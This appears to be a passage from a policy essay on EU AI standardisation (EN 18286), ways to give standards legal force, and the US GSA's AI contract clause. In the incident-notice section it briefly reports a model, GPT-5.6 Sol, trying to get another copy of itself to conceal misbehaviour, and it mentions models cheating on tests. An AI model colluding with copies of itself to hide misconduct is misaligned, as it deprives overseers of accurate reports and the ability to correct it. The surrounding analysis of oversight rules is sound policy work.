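Under the draft's structure, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would start by identifying the legal requirements that apply to its product and planning how to meet them. It would assign responsibilities, provide resources and make sure its staff were competent. It would then divide the product's life into stages, from the first idea to retirement, and control the design, testing and data at each stage.

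The company's duties would continue after the sale. The draft covers suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring products in use, and reporting serious incidents. If a customer complained that the software was rejecting older applicants, for example, the company would need a way to investigate, fix the cause and stop the problem from recurring. A provider can build these procedures into a management system it already has, such as one for medical devices, and scale them to its size.

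An auditor could check much of this by tracing a complaint or software update through the company's records. But the draft's table of contents lists no clause setting a maximum error rate for the job software. The draft also puts its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but adds no requirements.

The Commission assesses draft harmonised standards against criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, but these criteria fit EN 18286 awkwardly. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources, because Article 17 regulates how the company operates. The criteria on wording and testing are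 still a good guide for anyone drafting a performance standard.

EN 18286 shows that the standards route can work, but it does little to make frontier developers' promises to the White House binding, because it covers different duties. It applies when a company provides a high-risk system, and a powerful general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it might help someone build a weapon. The AI Act deals with such models separately, and the Code of Practice covers them.

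### The missing companions

A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity only for Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity need separate standards. None of those standards had legal effect when the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, because it was the first AI Act standard to be cited.

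CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the publication and called the standard one of the "first building blocks". It named risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas still to be covered. The iTeh store's entry for EN 18286 lists the risk-management standard, EN 18228, as under development. The job-software company could therefore show that it had the right procedures for assessing risk, but it would have no cited standard for the assessment itself.

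The gap also made EN 18286 harder to comment on. The enquiry draft refers readers to an annex of the risk-management standard for more about fundamental rights. That standard was then only a working draft, and CEN and CENELEC's rules allow working documents to be shared only among the bodies that cooperate in their work, so members of the public may not have been able to read the annex.

Progress on data standards has reportedly been faster. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes a press conference held by China's market regulator on 24 November 2026, where it was announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality developed under Chinese leadership. Even if CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard, it would have legal effect under the AI Act only if the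 Commission cited it. The standard is also a framework for processes, so it probably wouldn't settle how accurate or representative a particular dataset must be.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), late standards were one of the stated reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Do large companies dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The complaint was against the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

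The best available count seems to contradict the complaint. In March 2025 a task group within JTC 21 surveyed the committee's experts on their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

That figure should carry limited weight. It comes from a questionnaire, and people who care about inclusion may have been more likely to answer. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check the response rate or the categories. The Commission says it has no official statistics of its own, and that the platform's member list shows which national body appointed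 each expert but not who employs them.

Even an accurate headcount of a committee would be incomplete evidence of who influences its standards. A company that pays three engineers to attend every meeting can influence a text more than ten academics who attend when they have time. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 organizations for *European AI Standards*, found that smaller companies struggled to find the people and money for standards work, which gave larger ones an advantage. Interviews can't show how often that advantage changed a standard's wording, but they help explain how a committee with a balanced membership could still favor large firms.

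The strongest evidence that big tech does not dominate the process outright is that other organisations hold some of the leadership posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, so the group that produced EN 18286 had a convenor from outside big tech. The European Trade Union Confederation has led the task group on inclusiveness since it began in 2023, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, ANEC's environmental counterpart, seems mostly to observe.

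According to CEN-CENELEC, experts from the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability. CEN-CENELEC also says the standard turns legal requirements into verifiable processes and gives consumers stronger safeguards. Both claims come from the organisations that ran the process, and their short announcement doesn't identify a clause that ANEC won over industry's objections. This is evidence that ANEC took part, but it doesn't show how much ANEC changed the text.

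The EU pays for part of this participation. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000, and Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million in action grants. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that the groups still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a shortage of skills.

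The Commission also defends industry's central role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes engineering knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups to standards work, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good argument against banning conflicted experts but a weak one against disclosure, since a committee could let an engineer from a large developer write a clause and still name the engineer's employer publicly.

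### How closed is the work?

The complaint about secrecy has more support. CEN and CENELEC's rules say that working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who said what, or whom the speakers work for, unless it is in the official minutes or the person consents. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication meant to make AI standards more accessible, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

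Keeping committee discussions and drafts confidential has some benefits. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a test is easy to cheat if the remark won't appear under the employer's name. Standards bodies also sell their documents, and free drafts could cut into those sales. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from finding out which company asked the committee to weaken a requirement, or whether any did.

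CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about other standards. They pointed to a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Anyone can also comment during the public enquiry, but by then a working group may have spent two years agreeing on the structure, and a commenter who has not seen the earlier drafts may not know which alternatives the group rejected.

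Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, she put detailed questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). Much of the dispute depends on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards.

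The Commission argues that the second judgment doesn't apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. It says the judgment doesn't cover minutes and agendas either, and that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also points to existing controls: seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, it can refuse to cite a poor standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object after a citation.

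The Commission does use those controls, as its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows, but they mainly protect against a standard that fails to meet the law. They help less when several texts would meet the law and the committee chooses the one that is easiest for large companies. The commercial argument is also much stronger for a draft standard, which CEN and CENELEC may later sell, than for a list of meeting attendees.

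Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusion. But in an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that transparency remained unresolved. She noted that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and she wanted her staff to discuss with the Commission the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

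On 27 November 2026, six weeks after the citation of EN 18286, the European Ombudsman went further and announced a request to the Commission about the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request isn't legally binding, so the Commission can decline it.

The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved smaller companies and social groups. A future request could also ask them to publish each expert's employer and a summary of how the working group dealt with major objections, which they could do without giving away the draft.

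## Giving a standard legal force without a new treaty

EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 with no change to its text. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this effect comes from the citation in the Official Journal rather than from the standard itself. Citation is one of four common ways for a government to give a voluntary standard legal force. A government can also write the standard into a rule, offer a legal defence to companies that follow it, or instruct public buyers to require it.

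### Citation under a statute

A statute that relies on citation sets a general duty, and the cited standard offers one accepted way to meet it. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, regulators must presume that a high-risk system or general-purpose model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited standard that covers those requirements (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

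This presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, according to the European Commission. Suppose a regulator suspects that a company selling job-ranking software handles complaints badly. If the company designed its own procedure, it has to show that the procedure satisfies Article 17, but if it followed EN 18286, the regulator has to show that the company departed from the standard or that its procedure breaks the law anyway.

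The presumption applies only where the standard matches the statute. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether citing EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Arthur Cox nevertheless thinks the citation does create one, and an amendment passed in July 2026 mentions presumption of conformity with both sections. That reading will probably prevail, though only a court could settle it.

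Following a cited standard is voluntary, but it can spare a company an outside inspection. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43 of the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or official substitutes for them, that cover every requirement in Section 2, so applying EN 18286 alone isn't enough.

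Article 41 lets the Commission write its own substitutes for standards, called common specifications. It can do so only after requesting a standard, and only if it has no suitable standard to cite and expects none soon. The standards bodies must also have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This power gives the Commission a useful threat against a committee that stalls, although its officials would need enough expertise to write the specifications.

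### Incorporation, legal defences and purchasing rules

Incorporation by reference makes a standard part of the rule that cites it. EU chemicals law, for example, limits the amount of nickel that jewellery may release onto the skin and requires companies to use CEN's test methods to show that they comply, so a jeweller can't choose an easier test. The legislature set the limit, and the standards body supplied the method.

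The same division of labour would suit the cyber test. But METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the choice of scoring rule can determine which models fall under a limit, so a legislature that left the scoring to a committee would hand it much of that decision.

A law can encourage companies to follow a standard, without requiring it, by giving those that do a legal defence. A 2018 Ohio law lets a company facing certain lawsuits over a data breach defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Texas's 2025 AI law similarly lets a company escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

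Legislators may find it easier to pass a legal defence for developers that follow a standard than a mandate to follow it. But a defence doesn't make a safety commitment binding, because a developer can ignore the standard and give up the protection. A defence can also do harm if the standard is weak. A developer that followed every procedure in a management-system standard might escape paying for damage its model caused.

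Purchasing rules set out what public buyers must require. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, for instance, obliges federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. In 2017 the agency that writes the detailed rules adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the World Wide Web Consortium had written as voluntary advice. Suppliers may now lose sales if their products fall short, though software companies that never sell to the federal government can ignore Section 508.

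| Route | Effect on a company that ignores the standard | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation under a statute | It must prove that it meets the law in another way | A statute already sets the duty, and several technical solutions could meet it |
| Incorporation by reference | It breaks the law | Everyone needs to use the same test or meet the same limit |
| Legal defence | It loses a protection if someone sues or prosecutes | Good practice is still unsettled, or a mandate lacks support |
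| Purchasing rule | It may lose public contracts | The government is a large customer, or no statute is likely soon |

A government can combine these routes. It could incorporate the cyber test method so that every developer measures the same thing, and let developers choose among several cited standards for protecting model weights.

### Which edition?

A dated reference names one edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026. An undated reference, or one to "the current edition", covers the latest edition the standards body has published.

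Citing a specific edition of a standard makes the duty predictable, but that edition can become outdated. The Section 508 rule of 2017 cited the 2008 edition of the web accessibility guidelines. Agencies had to comply from January 2018, and the World Wide Web Consortium published a newer edition that June. AI models change much faster than web pages, so a specific edition of a cyber test could soon become so easy that it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

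An undated reference solves that problem by letting the standards body change the law. If a statute required developers to meet "the current edition" of a security standard, a committee that included their own engineers could delete a requirement, and the legal duty would disappear without a parliamentary vote. This would fail the test of unilateral change if developers controlled the committee. Even if they didn't, it would give legislative power to people voters can't remove. The same problem arises when a public body writes the standard. The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a federal agency can change what a company must do to qualify under state law.

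Courts have taken this objection seriously. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a telecoms subsidy because the government agency kept the final say.

A US federal agency may incorporate only the edition of a standard that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, and later revisions have no legal force under the agency's rule until the agency amends it. The EU does much the same by citing dated editions. If CEN and CENELEC revise EN 18286, companies that follow the new edition will get no presumption of conformity from it until the Commission cites it.

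The American rule for toys is a good compromise. Congress made a private toy-safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory in 2008. When ASTM revises it, the revision becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. An AI statute could require "edition 1 of the test suite, or any later edition that the regulator has not rejected within 90 days". To use this veto effectively, the regulator would need staff who could judge a new edition in that time.

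A drafter also has to check the references inside the standard. Even if a statute names a dated edition to prevent automatic updating, that edition's test clause may cite another document without a date, so the legal requirements can still change when that document is revised.

### Two rulings on the status of standards

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), a builder sued its supplier after a youth centre in Dublin cracked. The supplier's crushed stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the contract called for stone that met an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard, given that a private organisation had written it.

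In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards. It reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because the Commission requests and supervises it, and its official publication gives it legal effect. The ruling weakened the argument that standards were purely private documents. It also gave the Commission a reason to examine drafts more strictly, since the Commission might have to answer for them in court, and this may have contributed to later delays.

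The Court also found, to the builder's benefit, that the European standard did not determine how an Irish court should establish a breach of contract. The presumption under EU product law also did not bind that court when it judged whether the stone was fit to sell. An AI supplier that followed a cited standard could therefore satisfy the regulator and still lose a lawsuit to its customer. A buyer that wants compliance judged by a particular test should specify the test, and when to run it, in the contract.

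*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P) arose after two nonprofit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the nickel test. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court overturned the refusal, reasoning that people need to be able to read a standard to know what the law requires of them.

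The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) accepts this consequence for AI, acknowledging that the public may request access to the harmonised standards written to support the AI Act. However, the Court did not abolish copyright in standards, and CEN's members can still sell them. A small developer can ask the Commission for a copy, but this takes longer than downloading one.

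### How standards cross borders

A standard can spread to other countries without a new treaty because existing treaties encourage governments to use it. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. A code annexed to the agreement applies a similar rule to standards bodies.

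Peru successfully used Article 2.4 to challenge an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species common in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its rule on that standard.

The EU could face a similar complaint if it made its own AI standards mandatory and passed over international ones such as ISO/IEC 42001. It would probably defend itself by citing the differences that led the Commission to reject that standard. The Commission's 2025 request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC standards only where these fit the AI Act's definitions and aims.

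The agreement offers only limited support for AI rules. It covers goods and not services, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet. It accepts national security as a legitimate aim, so governments have room to depart from international standards on the most dangerous capabilities. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, which makes rulings harder to enforce.

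Government purchases fall under a separate treaty, the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement. Under Article X, public buyers must, where appropriate, define what they need in terms of performance and base specifications on international standards where these exist. The procurement agreement covers many services, unlike the agreement on technical barriers. But it binds only about 50 of the WTO's 166 members, and China and India are not among them. It applies only to the agencies and contract sizes that each party has listed, and it exempts purchases indispensable for national security or defence.

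Under EU Directive 2014/24, a public buyer that names a standard has to add "or equivalent" and accept a bid that proves it meets the requirement in another way. This stops buyers from using standards to favor local suppliers, but it can reopen questions that the standard had settled. A bidder might offer results from a different cyber test, run in a different harness, and call them equivalent. The buyer should define equivalence in advance, for example by requiring the same networks, the same number of attempts and a copy of the model without safeguards.

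### Compared with the Council of Europe's convention

The obvious alternative is a treaty about AI itself. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Those states negotiated it for two years with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

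The convention had not taken effect by July 2026. It had 21 signatories, including every G7 member, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU isn't a member state, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states. It will take effect about three months after that.

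The standards route saves the most time where a suitable statute or purchasing authority already exists. EN 18286 took less than 41 months from request to citation, but it has legal force only because of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. Europe therefore took about five and a half years from that proposal to give one AI standard legal effect.

The convention has the more impressive list of governments, but it puts obligations on states, and each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. The text also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. A cited standard affects any company that sells a covered product in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, but it doesn't affect models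 that stay off the European market.

The standards route is also easier to enforce. A regulator can act against a company that breaks the AI Act, and a buyer can cancel a contract. The convention requires its parties to provide domestic remedies and oversight and to report to one another, but it has no court of its own and no power to fine a developer.

The convention has a better claim to democratic consent than a standard does. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament also passed the AI Act, but it never voted on the clauses of EN 18286. Letting a committee decide how to keep records of complaints is tolerable, but letting it decide how much danger is acceptable is harder to defend. That is a good reason for legislators to set thresholds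 themselves.

The convention and technical standards can also work together. A party to the convention still needs detailed rules for companies, and a standard could supply them.

### The missing standard for frontier models

The AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and these duties cover most of the developers' promises about dangerous capabilities. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. EN 18286 does not support any of these duties.

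Article 55 has applied since August 2025 without a harmonised standard, whereas the duties that EN 18286 supports have one but will not apply until December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that even then, the Act will cover operators of systems already in service only if those systems' design changes significantly, although the position of public authorities is less clear.

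The AI Act allows a standard for frontier models. Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, and its second paragraph, in the copy on SpringLex, requires the Commission to request standards for the duties covering those models "as applicable". But the ten subjects in the Commission's 2025 request, from risk management to conformity assessment, all concern high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments require another request, also for high-risk duties, to help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

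The Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it can first test the voluntary code of practice, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested such a standard.

There is a reasonable case for waiting to adopt a standard. Testers still disagree about basic matters, such as how to score a model that cheats, and a standard adopted now could lock in a poor method. Under the code, developers and regulators can also get practice with the duties before a standard sets the details.

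But developers that follow the code don't get a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. The July 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Because Article 41 requires a prior request, the Commission can't currently write common specifications for these models. It can impose common rules another way, but only if it finds the code inadequate.

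Delaying the request for a standard also lengthens an already slow process. If the Commission requested a frontier standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission would cite the standard in mid-2030. It could shorten that time by funding work on test methods now. Until a standard exists, a government that wants to hold a frontier developer to a precise safety test will need to write the test into its own legislation or purchase contracts.

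## Putting the requirement into a government contract

A government buyer can apply the cyber test when it decides who may bid, what it will accept, which bid wins, or what the supplier must do after signing. The choice affects which companies the test covers and what they lose by failing it.

The most prominent recent attempt to write AI terms into public contracts comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other public bodies can buy from. In August 2025 it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue open to federal, state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA has had a standard clause for buying large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, since 19 October 2026.

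### Before anyone signs

A buyer can start by excluding suppliers that lack a basic qualification, such as a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This is easy to check, because an official only has to look at the certificate. But the qualification applies to the company rather than the model, and an unqualified developer can sell through a qualified partner. While OpenAI and Anthropic waited for accreditation under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, they offered their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms. That was reasonable under a rule about secure hosting. Developers could use the same route to avoid a rule about dangerous models, unless it required the developer to qualify as well as the bidder.

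The technical specification describes the product the buyer will accept, and a bid that doesn't meet it fails, however cheap it is. Before the contract is signed, the specification is therefore the best place for a safety threshold. The buyer could require that an approved laboratory has run the cyber test on the model, and that the model broke into fewer than five of the 50 networks. The specification should identify the exact version of the model, or a bidder could submit a cautious version to the laboratory and deliver a different one to the buyer.

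EU law limits what a specification can require. Directive 2014/24 lets buyers set requirements for how a supplier makes a product, if those requirements relate to the purchase. Its recitals rule out demands about a bidder's general corporate policy. A ministry could therefore require tests of the model it is buying, but probably couldn't require the developer to test every model it builds.

Award criteria give points to the bids that remain, so a supplier can make up for poor safety with a low price. Suppose a buyer offers up to 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for safety. One bidder scores 45, 25 and 10, for a total of 80. A rival with a cheaper and more dangerous model scores 60, 25 and 1, and wins with 86. Points can reward suppliers that do better than the minimum, but they can't replace the minimum. The buyer also has to copy the winner's safety promises into the contract,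 or the supplier can drop them once it has won.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

A contract term still applies after the award, when the supplier may want to change the model. GSA published the first draft of its terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June. It issued the final text on 28 September in memo RGO-2026-01.

| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final text |
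|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Licence | Irrevocable for the length of the contract, for "any lawful Government purpose" | GSA pulls back from that licence | A licence to use the model |
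| Incident notice | 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours, for any incident affecting a company that handles government data | 72 hours, for an incident affecting the model that may also affect government data |
| Foreign AI | A ban | A preference for American systems | A preference for American systems |
| Supply chain | The main contractor answers for its AI provider's compliance | Separate companion clauses for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that work on the AI system and handle government data |
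| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap, for breach of the "unbiased AI" terms | A cap | Up to 25% of the affected order |

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which requires its contracting staff to use new wording in place of the published regulation. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. Suppliers can't change the clause on their own, but GSA can withdraw it more easily than it could repeal a rule.

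The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers can choose to add it to older contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Suppliers already on the Multiple Award Schedule receive it through a contract update. That update is planned for 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley Rein, which expects formal rulemaking to follow.

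The narrower scope is sensible for a rule about government data. Under the March draft, a contractor that used AI to help write its monthly report might have had to comply. The final clause excludes a contractor's internal tools unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The June draft exempted models in common commercial products such as word processors, but the final clause covers document and productivity software if a language model is a material feature. It may therefore now cover a word processor with a prominent writing assistant.

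Suppliers will have an incentive to call their language models minor features. The clause is "self-deleting" (Mondaq, 2026), so it drops out of the contract automatically when an exclusion applies. A supplier could decide that its model is incidental to the product without telling anyone. A careful contracting officer would prevent this by stating in the order that the clause applies.

The licence in the March draft would have weakened some safety commitments. It barred the AI system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier didn't have to retrain the model. A government contract could therefore have overridden a developer's public promise not to allow a certain use. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft appeared during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over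 similar wording. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the June retreat from that licence as a key protection for contractors.

The final clause still takes precedence over any commercial terms that conflict with it. A developer's ban on some use of its model therefore holds only if nothing in the clause contradicts it. The same rule would help a buyer that wanted more safeguards, because a supplier couldn't use its standard terms of service to avoid a testing requirement.

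### Data terms and safety terms

The clause is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data", and most of it protects the government's data. Some terms also affect how the model behaves or what the government can do about its behavior.

| Protects government data | Bears on the model's safety |
|---|---|
| The supplier may not train models on government data without permission | The supplier must report changes that weaken safeguards within seven days |
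| The supplier must keep the data in agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services | The supplier must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model |
| The supplier must separate the data from other customers' data | The government may run its own automated tests |
| The supplier must delete the data when the contract ends | The system must allow human oversight and intervention |
| The supplier must report incidents that may affect the data within 72 hours | The government may suspend use at any time |

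A model that could break into a power company's network might satisfy every term in the left-hand column. The terms on the right are more relevant to developers' safety promises, but none sets a limit on how dangerous the model may be.

#### Notice of changes

The seven-day notice is the closest thing in the clause to a promise about safeguards. It covers changes that materially decrease "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increase biased output, or make answers less truthful. Without such a term, an agency might never learn that its supplier had loosened a filter, because the product would look the same.

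The notice can come too late. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified the change, so an agency could have used a weaker model for weeks before anyone noticed. The supplier also judges whether a change is material, and a supplier that doesn't measure its safeguards has little to report. A better term would require the supplier to rerun a fixed test before each change and report any drop in the score larger than a stated amount.

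Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a stricter rule for adding or replacing a model, which requires 30 days' advance written notice. Oddly, a supplier apparently has to give this notice before installing a safer model, but can weaken the safeguards on the existing one and report the change afterwards. If an outside developer withdraws a model, the supplier must tell the government within five business days of the developer's notice.

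The March draft also let an agency and supplier agree to revise the change-notice terms, but not the testing terms, for a particular order. A buyer that doesn't want a safety duty negotiated away should similarly list the paragraphs its officials can't agree to change.

#### Notice of incidents

The 72-hour notice would not cover some important safety incidents. If a model the government had bought tried to have another copy of itself conceal misbehaviour, as GPT-5.6 Sol did inside OpenAI, the supplier probably wouldn't have to report it unless government data was at risk. A safety clause would need its own definition of an incident, which might include attempts to deceive a tester or exceed the permissions a user had given.

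Suppliers must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This period begins only when the supplier has "actual knowledge" of the violation, so a supplier can postpone the duty by not investigating. The drafter could instead start the period when a competent supplier should have found the violation, and require regular checks.

#### Government testing

The government can test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. Under the March draft, the supplier would provide tools for running automated tests on the live system, and the government could keep its questions and methods secret so that a developer couldn't train its model to pass the tests.

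But a right to test doesn't oblige any agency to use it, and many agencies lack the staff to run tests. The clause also doesn't set a passing score. Under the March wording, the government would test the version its own users had, with the safeguards on, and those safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. Tests that begin after the contract is awarded also can't prevent a release.

#### Oversight, suspension and termination

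The human-oversight term mainly requires keeping a usable record. If the system searches for documents or takes several steps to finish a task, it must give the government a summary of the steps it recorded. An official could use the summary to find out which files an AI agent opened, but not necessarily why, because the clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

Suspension is the quickest remedy. By removing the phrase about performance problems, GSA let agencies stop using a model without first proving that something had gone wrong. This is useful for safety because an agency may have to act before the evidence of danger is complete. But suspension protects only the agency, because the supplier can still sell the model to everyone else. An agency with no substitute may also hesitate to suspend a system its staff use every day.

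The 25% cap limits what a supplier owes for removing the system after the government terminates an order for cause. On a $4 million order, the supplier would owe at most $1 million. The June draft also required the government to give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating. A large developer could easily afford the capped sum, so losing future sales probably matters more. US contracting officers record terminations for cause in a database that other agencies consult before they award contracts.

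### Industry's objections

Governments often buy AI from a company that builds a service around someone else's model. The model's developer can ignore the government's contract unless it includes a flow-down term, which obliges the main contractor to impose its duties on the companies further along the supply chain. Such a term may make a company responsible for something it can't control.

GSA received over 75 comments on the June draft, and many concerned this problem. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold its platform, which can run other companies' models, responsible for how those models behave. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement,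 which represents federal suppliers, said that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its provider's staff from reading data.

Nvidia warned that the government would lose access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their publishers couldn't fulfil the flow-down terms. A publisher may not know that a contractor is using its model and may never see government data. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable and asked GSA for a phased timetable.

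GSA accepted much of this. The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. The main contractor must make its "best efforts" to vet them, and can rely on their written assurances and existing audits. The contractor doesn't have to extend the rules on foreign control to fully open models, whose code and training data are public as well as their weights. That exception doesn't cover models whose weights alone are public. GSA issued the final text only three weeks before it took effect for new solicitations, though the change reaches existing contracts more slowly.

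The agency also replaced its demand for politically neutral models with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that several earlier critics were relieved, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public market. Companies didn't get everything they wanted, since the clause still overrides their commercial terms and the contractor is still responsible for implementing it.

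According to Mondaq, the final text still refers to the four supply-chain roles from June, although GSA deleted their definitions and the companion clauses. A contractor and a subcontractor could now disagree about which of them a sentence covers, and a court might have to decide.

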